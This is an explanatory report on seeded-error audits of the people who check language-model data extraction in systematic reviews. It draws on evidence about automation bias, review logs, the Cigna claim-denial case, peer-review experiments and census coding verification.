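# Seeded-error audits of human checks on AI data extraction

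## What checking an AI extraction involves

A seeded-error audit tests the people who check an AI model's work, which in this report is data extraction for systematic reviews. The auditor adds known mistakes to the model's outputs, lets the checking go ahead as usual, and counts how many of those mistakes the checkers catch. No review team appears to have published such an audit, so much of the relevant evidence comes from other fields, such as medicine and airport screening.

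In a systematic review, a team gathers all the studies that bear on a question, such as whether a drug prevents migraine, and summarises them using a method fixed in advance. Before the team can pool the results, it has to copy them from the study reports into a table. This step is called extraction, and each entry in the table is a value. Extraction is slow, and people make mistakes. *EviSearch* (2026), a paper on an AI extraction system for clinical trials, cites a large audit of published meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several studies' results) in which the extracted data could not be reproduced for 17% of trials. The paper also notes that extraction has to be repeated in living systematic reviews, which teams update as new trials appear.

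It is therefore appealing to let a large language model fill in the table and have a person check it. Mistakes that person misses tend to stay in. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) warn that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect extraction errors. Their chapter, *Collecting data*, is in the handbook that the health research organisation Cochrane publishes for review authors.

### Five values from one trial

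In a hypothetical trial of a phone app for insomnia, researchers randomly assigned 212 adults, half to the app and half to a leaflet, and scored everyone's insomnia on a 28-point questionnaire 12 weeks later. A model has extracted five values for the app group from the trial report into a table. The checker has the table on one side of the screen and the report's PDF on the other.

| Value | Model's entry | Where the checker has to look | What the report gives |
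|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned to the app | 106 | Flow diagram of participants | 106 |
| People analysed at 12 weeks | 106 | Last box of the flow diagram | 94 |
| Mean insomnia score at 12 weeks | 9.8 | Results table, app column, 12-week row | 9.8 |
| Standard deviation of that score | 0.6 | Results table and its footnote | 0.6 is the standard error; the standard deviation is about 5.8 |
| Serious adverse events | "Not reported" | The whole report and its supplement | Two hospital admissions |

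Two of the five are right, and confirming them takes seconds. Even the mean needs some care, though, because the pre-treatment score is probably one row up and the leaflet group's score one column across.

The error in the second value is harder to catch. The number 106 is in the paper, so a checker who searches the PDF will find it and may well move on. The checker will notice the error only by asking which 106 people the number refers to. Li and colleagues note that it is not always obvious which sample size belongs to a particular result, and they suggest using the flow diagram, or drawing one if the report has none.

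Checking the fourth value requires a calculation. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, while a standard error measures how precisely the study has estimated the mean. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so the standard deviation here is 0.6 × √94, or about 5.8. A checker who had accepted the wrong sample size of 106 would get 6.2. Leaving the value at 0.6 would make the variance 94 times too small, and since meta-analyses give more weight to results with less variance, this trial could far outweigh the others.

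The fifth value, "not reported", is a statement about the entire document, so the checker can only confirm it by reading all of it. Li and colleagues caution that text searches can't replace reading, because reports use different terms for the same thing. A search for "adverse" would miss a sentence about two people who went into hospital.

Researchers have recorded errors like those in the second and fifth rows. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the most common mistake was entering "not specified" when the paper did contain the information, and several sample-size errors gave the baseline sample as the follow-up sample. *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, a test of an earlier Claude model on trial reports, found 98 wrong extractions among 1,873 items, and 79 of the 98 concerned numbers of participants. Most of these errors are plausible, and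 many are real numbers taken from the wrong part of the paper. Invented values seem to be rarer.

### Who extracts and who checks

Review teams guarded against extraction errors long before language models. In independent extraction, two people each read the report and fill in their own table without seeing the other's, then compare tables and settle the differences. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* makes this mandatory for outcome data and "highly desirable" for descriptions of the studies. The method doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an error. If one person writes 106 and the other writes 94, comparing the tables reveals the mismatch, and an error goes undetected only if both people make it in the same way.

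In the arrangement that takes less work, one person extracts the data and a second person checks the finished table against the report. This is called dependent verification, because the verifier sees the first answer instead of producing a second one without seeing it. A disagreement is recorded only if the verifier notices and records it. If the verifier reads 106 in the table, glances at the PDF and approves the number, the table looks the same as it would after a careful check.

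When people extract data, adding a second person reduces errors considerably but still leaves many, and the evidence slightly favours having the two work independently over having one verify the other's work. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk that drew on four earlier studies, reported error rates of 34% to 36% for one person, 16% to 24% for one person plus a verifier, and 14% to 16% for two people working independently. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students, found much higher rates. Double-checking reduced the share of studies with errors from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for trials of other treatments. The students' inexperience may partly explain the higher rates.

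In the newest workflow, an AI model replaces the person who does the first extraction. For example, in *Beyond Mechanical Load*, a 2025 review of tendon injuries in sport, a language model helped set up the extraction tables, and two reviewers then cross-checked each entry against the original papers. This is still formally dependent verification, but using AI for the first answer introduces a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may accept a wrong entry or fail to notice that something is missing.

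*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals who use AI to draft clinical documents. Respondents reported verifying 70% of the drafted content on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more verified less. This is consistent with automation bias, but also with experienced people choosing sensibly where to look, and the survey data cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

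Some teams avoid the problem by having people extract the data first. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, the reviewers completed an independent extraction before they consulted Claude's. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), which assembled a dataset of method comparisons from research papers, also had people extract first and used GPT-4 as a second check, expressly to avoid automation bias. With this order, people still do all of the extraction, and teams usually bring in a model to save that labour.

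### Caught, missed and wrongly flagged

A checker either accepts each value or flags it as wrong, and the value itself is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are for an imaginary table of 200 values, 20 of them wrong. A missing value, like the adverse events above, counts as wrong.

| | Checker flags it | Checker accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value is wrong** | Caught error: 15 | Missed error: 5 | 20 |
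| **Value is right** | False alarm: 9 | Correct acceptance: 171 | 180 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong values that the checker flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of right values that the checker flags, here 9 out of 180, or 5%. Each rate uses only its own row of the table, so neither depends directly on how many errors the model made. A checker can also detect an error but fail to correct it, for example by noticing that 106 is wrong and then typing 49 instead of the correct value, 94.

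Both the detection rate and the false alarm rate are needed to tell whether someone really checked the values. This checker flagged 24 values. Someone who flagged 24 at random, without opening any PDFs, would leave a similar-looking record but on average would catch only 2.4 of the 20 errors, with a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 12% each. Both rates would be 100% for someone who flagged everything and zero for someone who accepted everything. Genuine checking means flagging wrong values more often than right ones because of what the source shows.

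The last condition matters because a knowledgeable person can spot errors better than chance without opening the report. A statistician, for example, might flag a standard deviation of 0.6 on a 28-point questionnaire because it looks too small. That skill is useful, but it would never lead anyone to the 94, because 106 looks plausible.

### Six reviews with and without Claude

The best evidence so far on the AI-first workflow comes from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). The study ran two extraction processes side by side in six ongoing systematic reviews, on subjects from hospital-acquired infections to the care of bereaved people. The reviews supplied 9,341 data elements (called values here) from 63 studies.

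Gartlehner (2024) described the procedure in an earlier talk with the same title. In one team, one person extracted the data and a second checked them for completeness and accuracy. The other team wrote prompts, Claude extracted the data, and a person checked them. Adjudicators then compared the two teams' tables without knowing which team had produced which. The first adjudicator consulted the original articles, decided which team had erred and rated how serious the error was. A second reviewed all the disagreements, and a third settled any disputes between the first two. The adjudicators corrected any errors in the human extraction, and the corrected version served as the reference standard.

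Data extraction with Claude and a human checker was 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for humans alone. Major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions if left uncorrected, made up 2.5% of values with Claude and 2.7% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Missed data was the most common error in both processes. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but in the review of nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, Gartlehner reported a median of 85 minutes with Claude and 60 without.

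This is encouraging for a team considering whether to replace the first human extractor. However, both processes relied on dependent verification, so the study did not test AI plus a checker against the independent extraction that Cochrane requires for outcome data. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial that comes closer to that comparison.

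The models were also old: Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models have improved considerably since then. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a similar comparison that is still planned, will use Claude Sonnet 4.6.

What the 91.0% cannot tell anyone is how good the checkers were. The published abstract gives no count of the errors that Claude made before a person looked at its output, and without that count the final figure fits almost any quality of checking. Suppose for simplicity that checkers properly corrected every error they caught and never spoiled a right value. Then

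remaining errors = errors before checking × (1 − detection rate).

With 9.0% of values still wrong at the end, the detection rate depends entirely on the model's initial error rate. In *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) reviewed tests of models from the same period and found that between 4% and 31% of extractions were wrong, with a median of 14%.

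| Share of the model's values wrong before checking | Detection rate that would leave 9.0% wrong |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0% |
| 14% | 36% |
| 31% | 71% |

So a checker who caught nothing and one who caught seven errors in ten could both have delivered the same table. A starting error rate of 4% would not fit unless the checkers added errors of their own. Better models make the final figure even less informative about the checker. If a model gets 98% of values right, someone who accepts every entry unread will deliver a table that is 98% accurate.

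The number of corrections does not show how many errors a check missed. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents for screening studies and extracting data, reports that checks against the sources corrected three values. Those three may have been all the errors or only a small part of them.

A team could measure the detection rate for real errors by saving the model's raw output and establishing the correct answer for every value, but that means redoing the extraction more carefully than the first time. Planting errors takes less work because someone already knows that the planted values are wrong. The share of them that the checker flags helps estimate how likely the check is to catch a wrong value, which the accuracy of the finished table doesn't show.

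## What edit rates and time per item can show

Before planting any errors, a team can look at the records it already has. Extraction software can log which values the checker changed, how long each approval took and whether the checker opened the study report. These logs take little effort to collect and sometimes show that nobody checked a value, but the team can't use them to calculate a detection rate.

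### One number from three unknowns

The edit rate is the share of all machine values that the checker changes. Let e be the share of values that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Out of N values, e·N are wrong, and the checker flags a share d of them. The other (1 − e)·N are right, and the checker flags a share f of those. If the checker changes every flagged value and nothing else, then adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

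edit rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f.

In the imaginary table of 200 values above, e was 10%, d was 75% and f was 5%. The edit rate was therefore 7.5% + 4.5% = 12%, or 24 values.

The log records only the edit rate, which is the left side of the equation. If a team sees an edit rate of 5% and the checker never changes a correct value (f = 0), many pairs of e and d could produce that rate.

| Share of values wrong (e) | Detection rate (d) | Edit rate | Values still wrong after checking |
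|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 95% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The last table has more than fifty times as many remaining errors as the first, but their edit logs look the same. If f can be above zero, the edit log is even less informative, because every edit could have replaced a correct value with a wrong one.

A change in the edit rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a team switches to a better model and the share of wrong values falls from 10% to 2%. If the checker still catches 75% of errors, the edit rate falls from 7.5% to 1.5%. But the edit rate would fall by the same amount if the team kept the old model and the checker's detection rate dropped to 15%. After checking, 0.5% of values would still be wrong in the first case and 8.5% in the second.

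Cosmetic edits raise the edit rate. Checkers change 9.8 to 9.80, or "app" to "mobile app", and the software records an edit each time. If 2% of values are wrong, and a checker corrects half of them and reformats 4% of the right ones, the edit rate is 4.9%. About four-fifths of those edits corrected nothing. A team can avoid this problem by counting only edits that change a value's meaning. The form's design also affects the rate. If changing a value means typing a replacement and a reason, while accepting it takes one click, some checkers will accept doubtful values.

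A team that knew e could solve for d, but finding e means redoing the extraction for at least a sample of values.

### Clinicians and AI-drafted messages

Hospitals have logged how clinicians use AI output in a different task, replying to patients' messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital. For each reply, the clinician could start from GPT-4's draft or from a blank page.

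Clinicians chose the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of its wording. They therefore made much use of the AI's text in only about a quarter of all replies. Either 58% or about a quarter could be reported as the acceptance rate. In the replies that kept more of the draft, the median clinician still changed 18% of the words.

American hospitals mostly report lower figures. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists several live trials in which clinicians used 12% to 20% of drafts. In one of these trials, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), an analysis of audit logs from 75 health professionals in New York, found that use rose from 12% to 20% as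 the hospital refined its prompts. This rise would be expected if people respond to the quality of the drafts, so it need not mean that they became less careful.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured use, edits and time, which don't show how many drafts contained errors or how many errors the clinicians caught. I would therefore not infer safe use from the adoption figures, as they do.

Someone has to read the drafts to learn about their errors. In a simulated study that Hu and colleagues summarise, cancer doctors read GPT-4's drafts and judged that about 7% carried a risk of severe harm or death.

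The time records are also hard to interpret. In the Dutch hospital, the median reply took about as long when the clinician kept a fair part of the draft (153 seconds) as when the clinician started from a blank page (157 seconds). Clinicians with a draft read for longer before they began writing (53 seconds against 34) and spent less time writing. Those who discarded nearly all of the draft had read for 54 seconds, so reading time did not distinguish clinicians who accepted the AI's text from those who rejected it.

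Edits are easier to interpret in extraction than in message writing, because a message has no single correct wording. The number of people analysed in the insomnia trial is 94, so an edit from 106 to 94 is plainly a correction. In both tasks, however, edits don't reveal the errors that reviewers miss.

### The shortest possible check

Short times per item are more useful than long ones. A person needs some minimum time to open a report, find a number and compare it with the table, so a reviewer who approved an item faster than that did not check it.

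To estimate the minimum, a team can ask someone who already knows the report to find each value as fast as possible, several times over, in the software that the checkers use. The fastest attempt becomes the floor. Suppose it takes 4 seconds to open the PDF, 6 to reach a given page and 2 to compare one number. The five values from the insomnia trial would then need at least:

- 4 seconds to open the report
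- 10 seconds for the two sample sizes in the flow diagram
- 10 seconds for the mean and standard deviation in the results table
- 20 seconds to flick through 20 pages before confirming that adverse events are "not reported"

That makes 44 seconds, not counting the footnote or the calculation of the standard deviation. Someone who approved all five in 15 seconds did not check them all. The floor should be low enough to flag only impossibly fast approvals, because many good checkers work quickly.

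The team should apply the floor to a whole report rather than to the gap between two clicks. Some checkers compare the entire table with the PDF and then click approve fifty times in a row, which leaves gaps of under a second after a good check. Others read the report the day before or keep a printed copy on the desk. It is worth asking the checker before drawing any conclusion.

Long times prove much less. The screen may have been idle while the checker was on the phone. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded the 4% of messages with more than ten minutes of reading time because they thought these probably reflected interruptions, but a cut-off like that doesn't remove a four-minute phone call. A confusing table also takes longer to check, and may be where the checker makes mistakes. If someone opens a report and approves 50 values together 20 minutes later, the average of 24 seconds per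 value looks adequate, even if the checker spent the whole time on three of them.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, used time per claim as evidence against the American health insurer Cigna. Cigna's PXDX system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared the test or procedure on each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

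Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna disputes that figure, but a rougher estimate doesn't depend on it. According to a company scorecard, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those two months had about 40 working days, so a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had roughly 9.5 seconds per claim.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described the system as software for speeding up payments, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It gave its fullest answer in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without offering another, and said its doctors reviewed the procedure,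 diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

This defence depends on what a check has to include. Nine seconds is too short to read a patient's file, but it may be enough to compare two codes with a rule. A review team could have the same argument, because someone who thinks the job is to check that entries look plausible will work much faster than someone who thinks it is to find each number in the report. The team therefore needs to agree on what a check involves before it sets a minimum time.

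The courts have not settled the matter for Cigna. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for denied benefits, but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken the state's unfair competition law. By 24 August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to seek class-action status. Trial was then set for 30 November 2027, and a similar suit was under way in Connecticut.

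Even if the 1.2-second figure is right, it doesn't show how many of the 300,000 denials were mistaken. Some were, including ProPublica's main example, a patient's $350 vitamin D test that an outside reviewer found justified seven months after it was done. Successful appeals can't show the total either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

The way managers use time records can also make checking worse. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* that Cigna tracked every minute its staff doctors spent on decisions. One of them, Debby Day, was finding the wrong name, body part or disease in patients' files, and said her bosses told her to work faster. A review team that rewards speed should expect hasty approvals, but if it punishes speed, people can leave the PDF open while they do something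 else.

### Opened pages, runs of acceptance and drift

A record of which pages the checker opened can be stronger evidence than time. The 94 in the insomnia trial appears in the flow diagram, so if the PDF viewer never displayed that page, the checker did not compare the table with the diagram. Page records are especially useful for entries of "not reported", because confirming one means going through the whole report and its supplement. The records miss pages read in other programs or on paper, so the team has to ask everyone to use the built-in viewer. They also can't show whether the checker looked at the right box on an open page.

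How suspicious a long run of acceptances is depends on the model's error rate. If the checker never changes right values and the errors are scattered at random, the chance of accepting n values in a row is (1 − e·d)ⁿ, where e is the model's error rate and d is the share of errors the checker catches. For a checker who catches 75% of errors, the chances of accepting 200 values in a row are as follows.

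| Share of values wrong | Chance of 200 acceptances in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 6 million |
| 2% | About 5% |
| 0.5% | About 47% |

Such a run is very strong evidence that the checker is doing worse than 75% if the model is poor, but with a very good model, a checker at 75% would produce one about half the time. Real errors also tend to cluster, since a model that misreads one table may get several values wrong at once, which makes long clean runs more common than these figures suggest.

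A checker may also accept more values unchanged as a session goes on. Fatigue could cause this, but so could the order of the work, if the difficult outcome tables happen to come first. Putting the reports in random order removes that second explanation on average. A single session usually has too few edits to establish that the checker's habits changed. If a checker edits 8 of the first 100 values and 2 of the last 100, for example, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in ten even if the checker's habits stayed the same. The same drift over several sessions would be stronger evidence, but it would not show whether the checker had grown careless or had learned which kinds of value the model gets right.

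### What regulators make of routine agreement

Data protection law has faced a similar problem, because it treats a decision differently if a machine made it alone. The rules concern decisions with serious effects on individuals, such as refusing someone a loan, so they would not normally cover data extraction for a systematic review, though the same reasoning applies. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that official EU guidelines require human involvement that is "not a token review". In the UK, a law in force since February 2026 counts a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

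The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has treated routine agreement as a warning sign for years. In a 2019 post, it wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. According to a more exact law-firm summary, Data Protection Report (2019), monitoring should identify reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, and their decisions may then count as solely automated. The second condition is essential because even a perfect reviewer would agree 98% of the time with a model that is right 98% of the time.

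Under draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome in every case, and the organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved. A low agreement rate is not enough by itself, and neither are occasional spot checks. The ICO's recruitment findings in *Meaningful human involvement* include a manager who studies the high-scoring candidates but only glances at the low-scoring ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as rubber-stamped, however careful the manager was with the other candidates. For extraction, this is a reason to keep records for each value, since a good average can hide a column that nobody looked at.

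In its audit toolkit *Human review*, the ICO tells organisations to record when and why reviewers override the AI, and to give reviewers manageable caseloads. It also suggests going beyond logs with an optional measure called "mystery shopping", in which someone supplies deliberately misleading information to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. This is close to planting errors, but the toolkit describes it in a single line and doesn't explain how to run or score the exercise.

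### When the logs justify an audit

Only some of these records can rule out a check. The others are reasons to look more closely.

| Record | What it can rule out | When to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Total time on a report | A full check, if the time is below the floor and the checker did not read the report elsewhere | After any confirmed case |
| Pages displayed | A comparison with a page that the checker never opened in any form | When unopened pages recur, or cluster in one kind of value |
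| Run of acceptances | Nothing by itself | When the run would be very unlikely given the model's measured error rate |
| Edit rate | Nothing by itself | When it falls with no change of model, prompt or type of study |
| Acceptance over a session | Nothing by itself | When it rises repeatedly with reports in random order |

A team with clean logs may still want an audit, because errors that the checker missed are logged as acceptances, just as correct values are. For example, two checkers might each open the flow diagram of the insomnia trial, look at it for 30 seconds and accept a sample size. One correctly confirms 94, while the other accepts 106 after looking at the box for people assigned instead of the box for people analysed. Both logs show 30 seconds and no edit, so only someone who already knows that the answer is 94 can tell which checker missed an error.

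## How many planted errors people have caught in past studies

Researchers in several fields have given people work containing planted errors. People caught from about a fifth to about four-fifths of the errors. Much of the difference came from the kind of error.

### Emission values from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment similar to checking an AI extraction. The researchers recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, one per screen, and was asked whether the greenhouse gas figure stated above each table "according to the AI" was correct. The researchers had set these figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables, and had expert answers for all ten.

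Companies divide their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what the company emits directly, Scope 2 comes from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and business travel. On one screen, the sentence correctly gave a company's Scope 3 emissions for 2020 as 533 tonnes. If it had given 869, the figure for 2019, the participant would have had to notice that it came from the wrong column. The bottom of every screen showed the rules for a valid figure, including that it had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount.

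The researchers varied three things at random:

- Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it.
- The values for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

Because the first three tables were part of the manipulation, only the last seven counted towards the score. Four of those seven values were wrong.

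| Planted error | Share of checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Number that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

In the insomnia trial, entering 106 for the number of people analysed is a wrong-cell error, which a checker can catch by reading the labels carefully. Entering the standard error as the standard deviation is more like breaking a reporting rule, because the checker has to know what the number means. The online workers missed most errors of that kind even with the rules in front of them.

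Even the 77% may overstate how many errors people catch when checking extracted data. The participants had one table on the screen and one value to compare with it. Someone checking data against a trial report first has to find the right table, which may be in a supplement.

Participants also rejected correct values. The figure for the phone maker BlackBerry was right, but recognizing this required knowing that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from either the average for the local power grid or the particular electricity they have contracted to buy. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure, a false alarm rate of 79% for that table. Checkers who lack the background knowledge can therefore both miss errors and reject correct values.

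Overall, participants judged about 67% of the seven values correctly. Someone who flagged all seven without checking them would have scored 57%, since four were wrong.

### Effort, money and attitudes to AI

Participants who had to type the correct value flagged fewer values, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other participants, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to flag a value, but no worse at telling correct values from incorrect ones.

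For a review team, fewer false alarms do not make up for more missed errors. A false alarm usually leads to a second look at the report, while a missed error goes into the analysis. Extraction checkers normally have to supply the right value, so this effect probably occurs in most review teams. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those the first group flags.

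The bonus had no clear effect. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or the task may have been difficult for people who were already trying. Whether the first three values were right or wrong also made no difference to how people judged the other seven.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate but raised more false alarms. The researchers consider attitude the strongest predictor of performance that they measured. The result held after they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but they could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts may explain part of it.

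The experiment's design also favoured suspicious checkers, because more than half of the scored values were wrong. Suppose a suspicious checker catches 75% of errors and flags 15% of correct values, while a trusting one catches 65% and flags 10%. With four errors in seven values, the suspicious checker is right 79% of the time and the trusting one 76%. If only 5% of the values are wrong, the suspicious checker is right about 85% of the time and the trusting one about 89%. The suspicious checker still leaves fewer errors in the table, so accuracy is a poor measure of a checker when nearly all the values are correct.

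Time spent on the whole task had almost no correlation with accuracy (r below 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But when the researchers divided participants into four groups by time and adjusted for their other characteristics, those who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also raised more false alarms.

Both findings can be true. A simple correlation measures a straight-line relationship, and a few very long times from people who left the screen open during lunch can hide a real difference between those who rushed and those who didn't. Sorting people into four groups limits the influence of those extreme times. Adjusting for other characteristics may also have contributed to the different results.

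Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on incorrect values and 55 seconds on correct ones. They also averaged 55 seconds both when they judged a value correctly and when they misjudged it, so a team could not have used these times to find the missed errors.

### Doctors who checked AI drafts and suggestions

Expert knowledge helps people catch the kind of error that the online workers missed, but two experiments with doctors suggest that it's far from enough.

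Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics and practices around Baltimore and Washington to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained known errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

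The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. On average they missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the experiment for clinicians. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

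Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. That is at least four physicians per draft, and in a log their edits would have looked like evidence of checking.

Unlike someone checking an extraction, the physicians had no published report to compare each statement against. For the two most dangerous drafts, they also had to notice that something urgent was missing. The closest match in extraction is a "not reported" entry, where the checker has to find what the model left out. The experiment also had only four faulty drafts, so a different choice of errors could have given quite a different average.

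Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, review staff could miss an even larger share of errors, because a good extraction model gets far fewer than 4 in 18 values wrong. But the researchers didn't test this explanation by varying the share of faulty drafts.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much experience can help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

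When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time at every level of experience. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. These figures may understate how often they noticed an error, because a radiologist who rejected the wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category was not counted as correct.

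### Manuscripts with planted flaws

Long before language models existed, medical journals planted errors in papers to see what was noticed by their peer reviewers, the researchers who assess a paper before it is published.

In the largest of these experiments, Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of peer review, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors per paper, or 29% to 33%. Reviewers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the paper with the lowest average.

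*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the papers as reports of randomised trials with the authors' names removed. Extraction checkers read the same kind of document, but they have to accept or flag every value. A peer reviewer comments freely on the whole paper, and may notice a flaw without mentioning it or stop after finding two that seem fatal. About 30% is therefore probably too low an estimate for extraction, at least for errors that the checker can find by comparing two numbers.

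An earlier randomised trial, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), tested two changes to how medical journals review papers. Traditionally, reviewers know who wrote a paper but stay anonymous to the authors. The researchers sent a modified paper to 420 reviewers at a general medical journal, hid the authors' identities from some of them and asked some to sign their reports. The 221 who sent in a report commented on an average of two weaknesses each. The average ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 across the conditions, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

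Reviewers who had to sign their reports and online workers who were offered a 75 pence bonus had a reason to be more careful, but neither incentive had a clear effect. This evidence is limited because both incentives are weak. Still, a low detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that a review team's checkers need more motivation. They may need training in what the values mean, or a tool that takes them straight to the right table.

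Editors seemed to know who their better reviewers were. Callaham and colleagues compared editors' ratings of reviewers with the number of flaws each reviewer reported in a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor guide to how many flaws they would find, and the same caution applies to acceptance rates in an extraction log. A supervisor who regularly reads a checker's work may know more about how well that person finds errors than the log shows. However, the editors were rating full written reviews, which reveal more about a person's thinking than a column of approvals.

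### Coding with the first answer in view

Statistical agencies have measured dependent verification for decades, mostly in coding. People describe their jobs in their own words on a census form, and a clerk assigns each description a number from a fixed list. In dependent verification, a second clerk sees both the form and the number and decides whether to change the number. These studies used real errors made by the first clerk, so they avoid the question of whether planted errors are realistic.

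*Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes a test of the verification in Sweden's 1965 census. Three skilled coders each recoded a sample without seeing one another's answers, and the researchers treated the majority answer as correct. They could then count the wrong codes before and after the verifier's check.

| Item coded | Wrong before checking | Wrong after checking | Share of errors removed |
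|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 19 of 1,147 (about 1.6%) | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 80 of 548 (14.6%) | 53 | 34% |

Relationship to the head of household was an easy item with a one-digit code, and the skilled coders rarely disagreed about it. Industry had a three-digit code and much vaguer descriptions. The industry codes had more errors, and verifiers removed a smaller share of them, presumably because the descriptions that confused the first clerk also confused the second.

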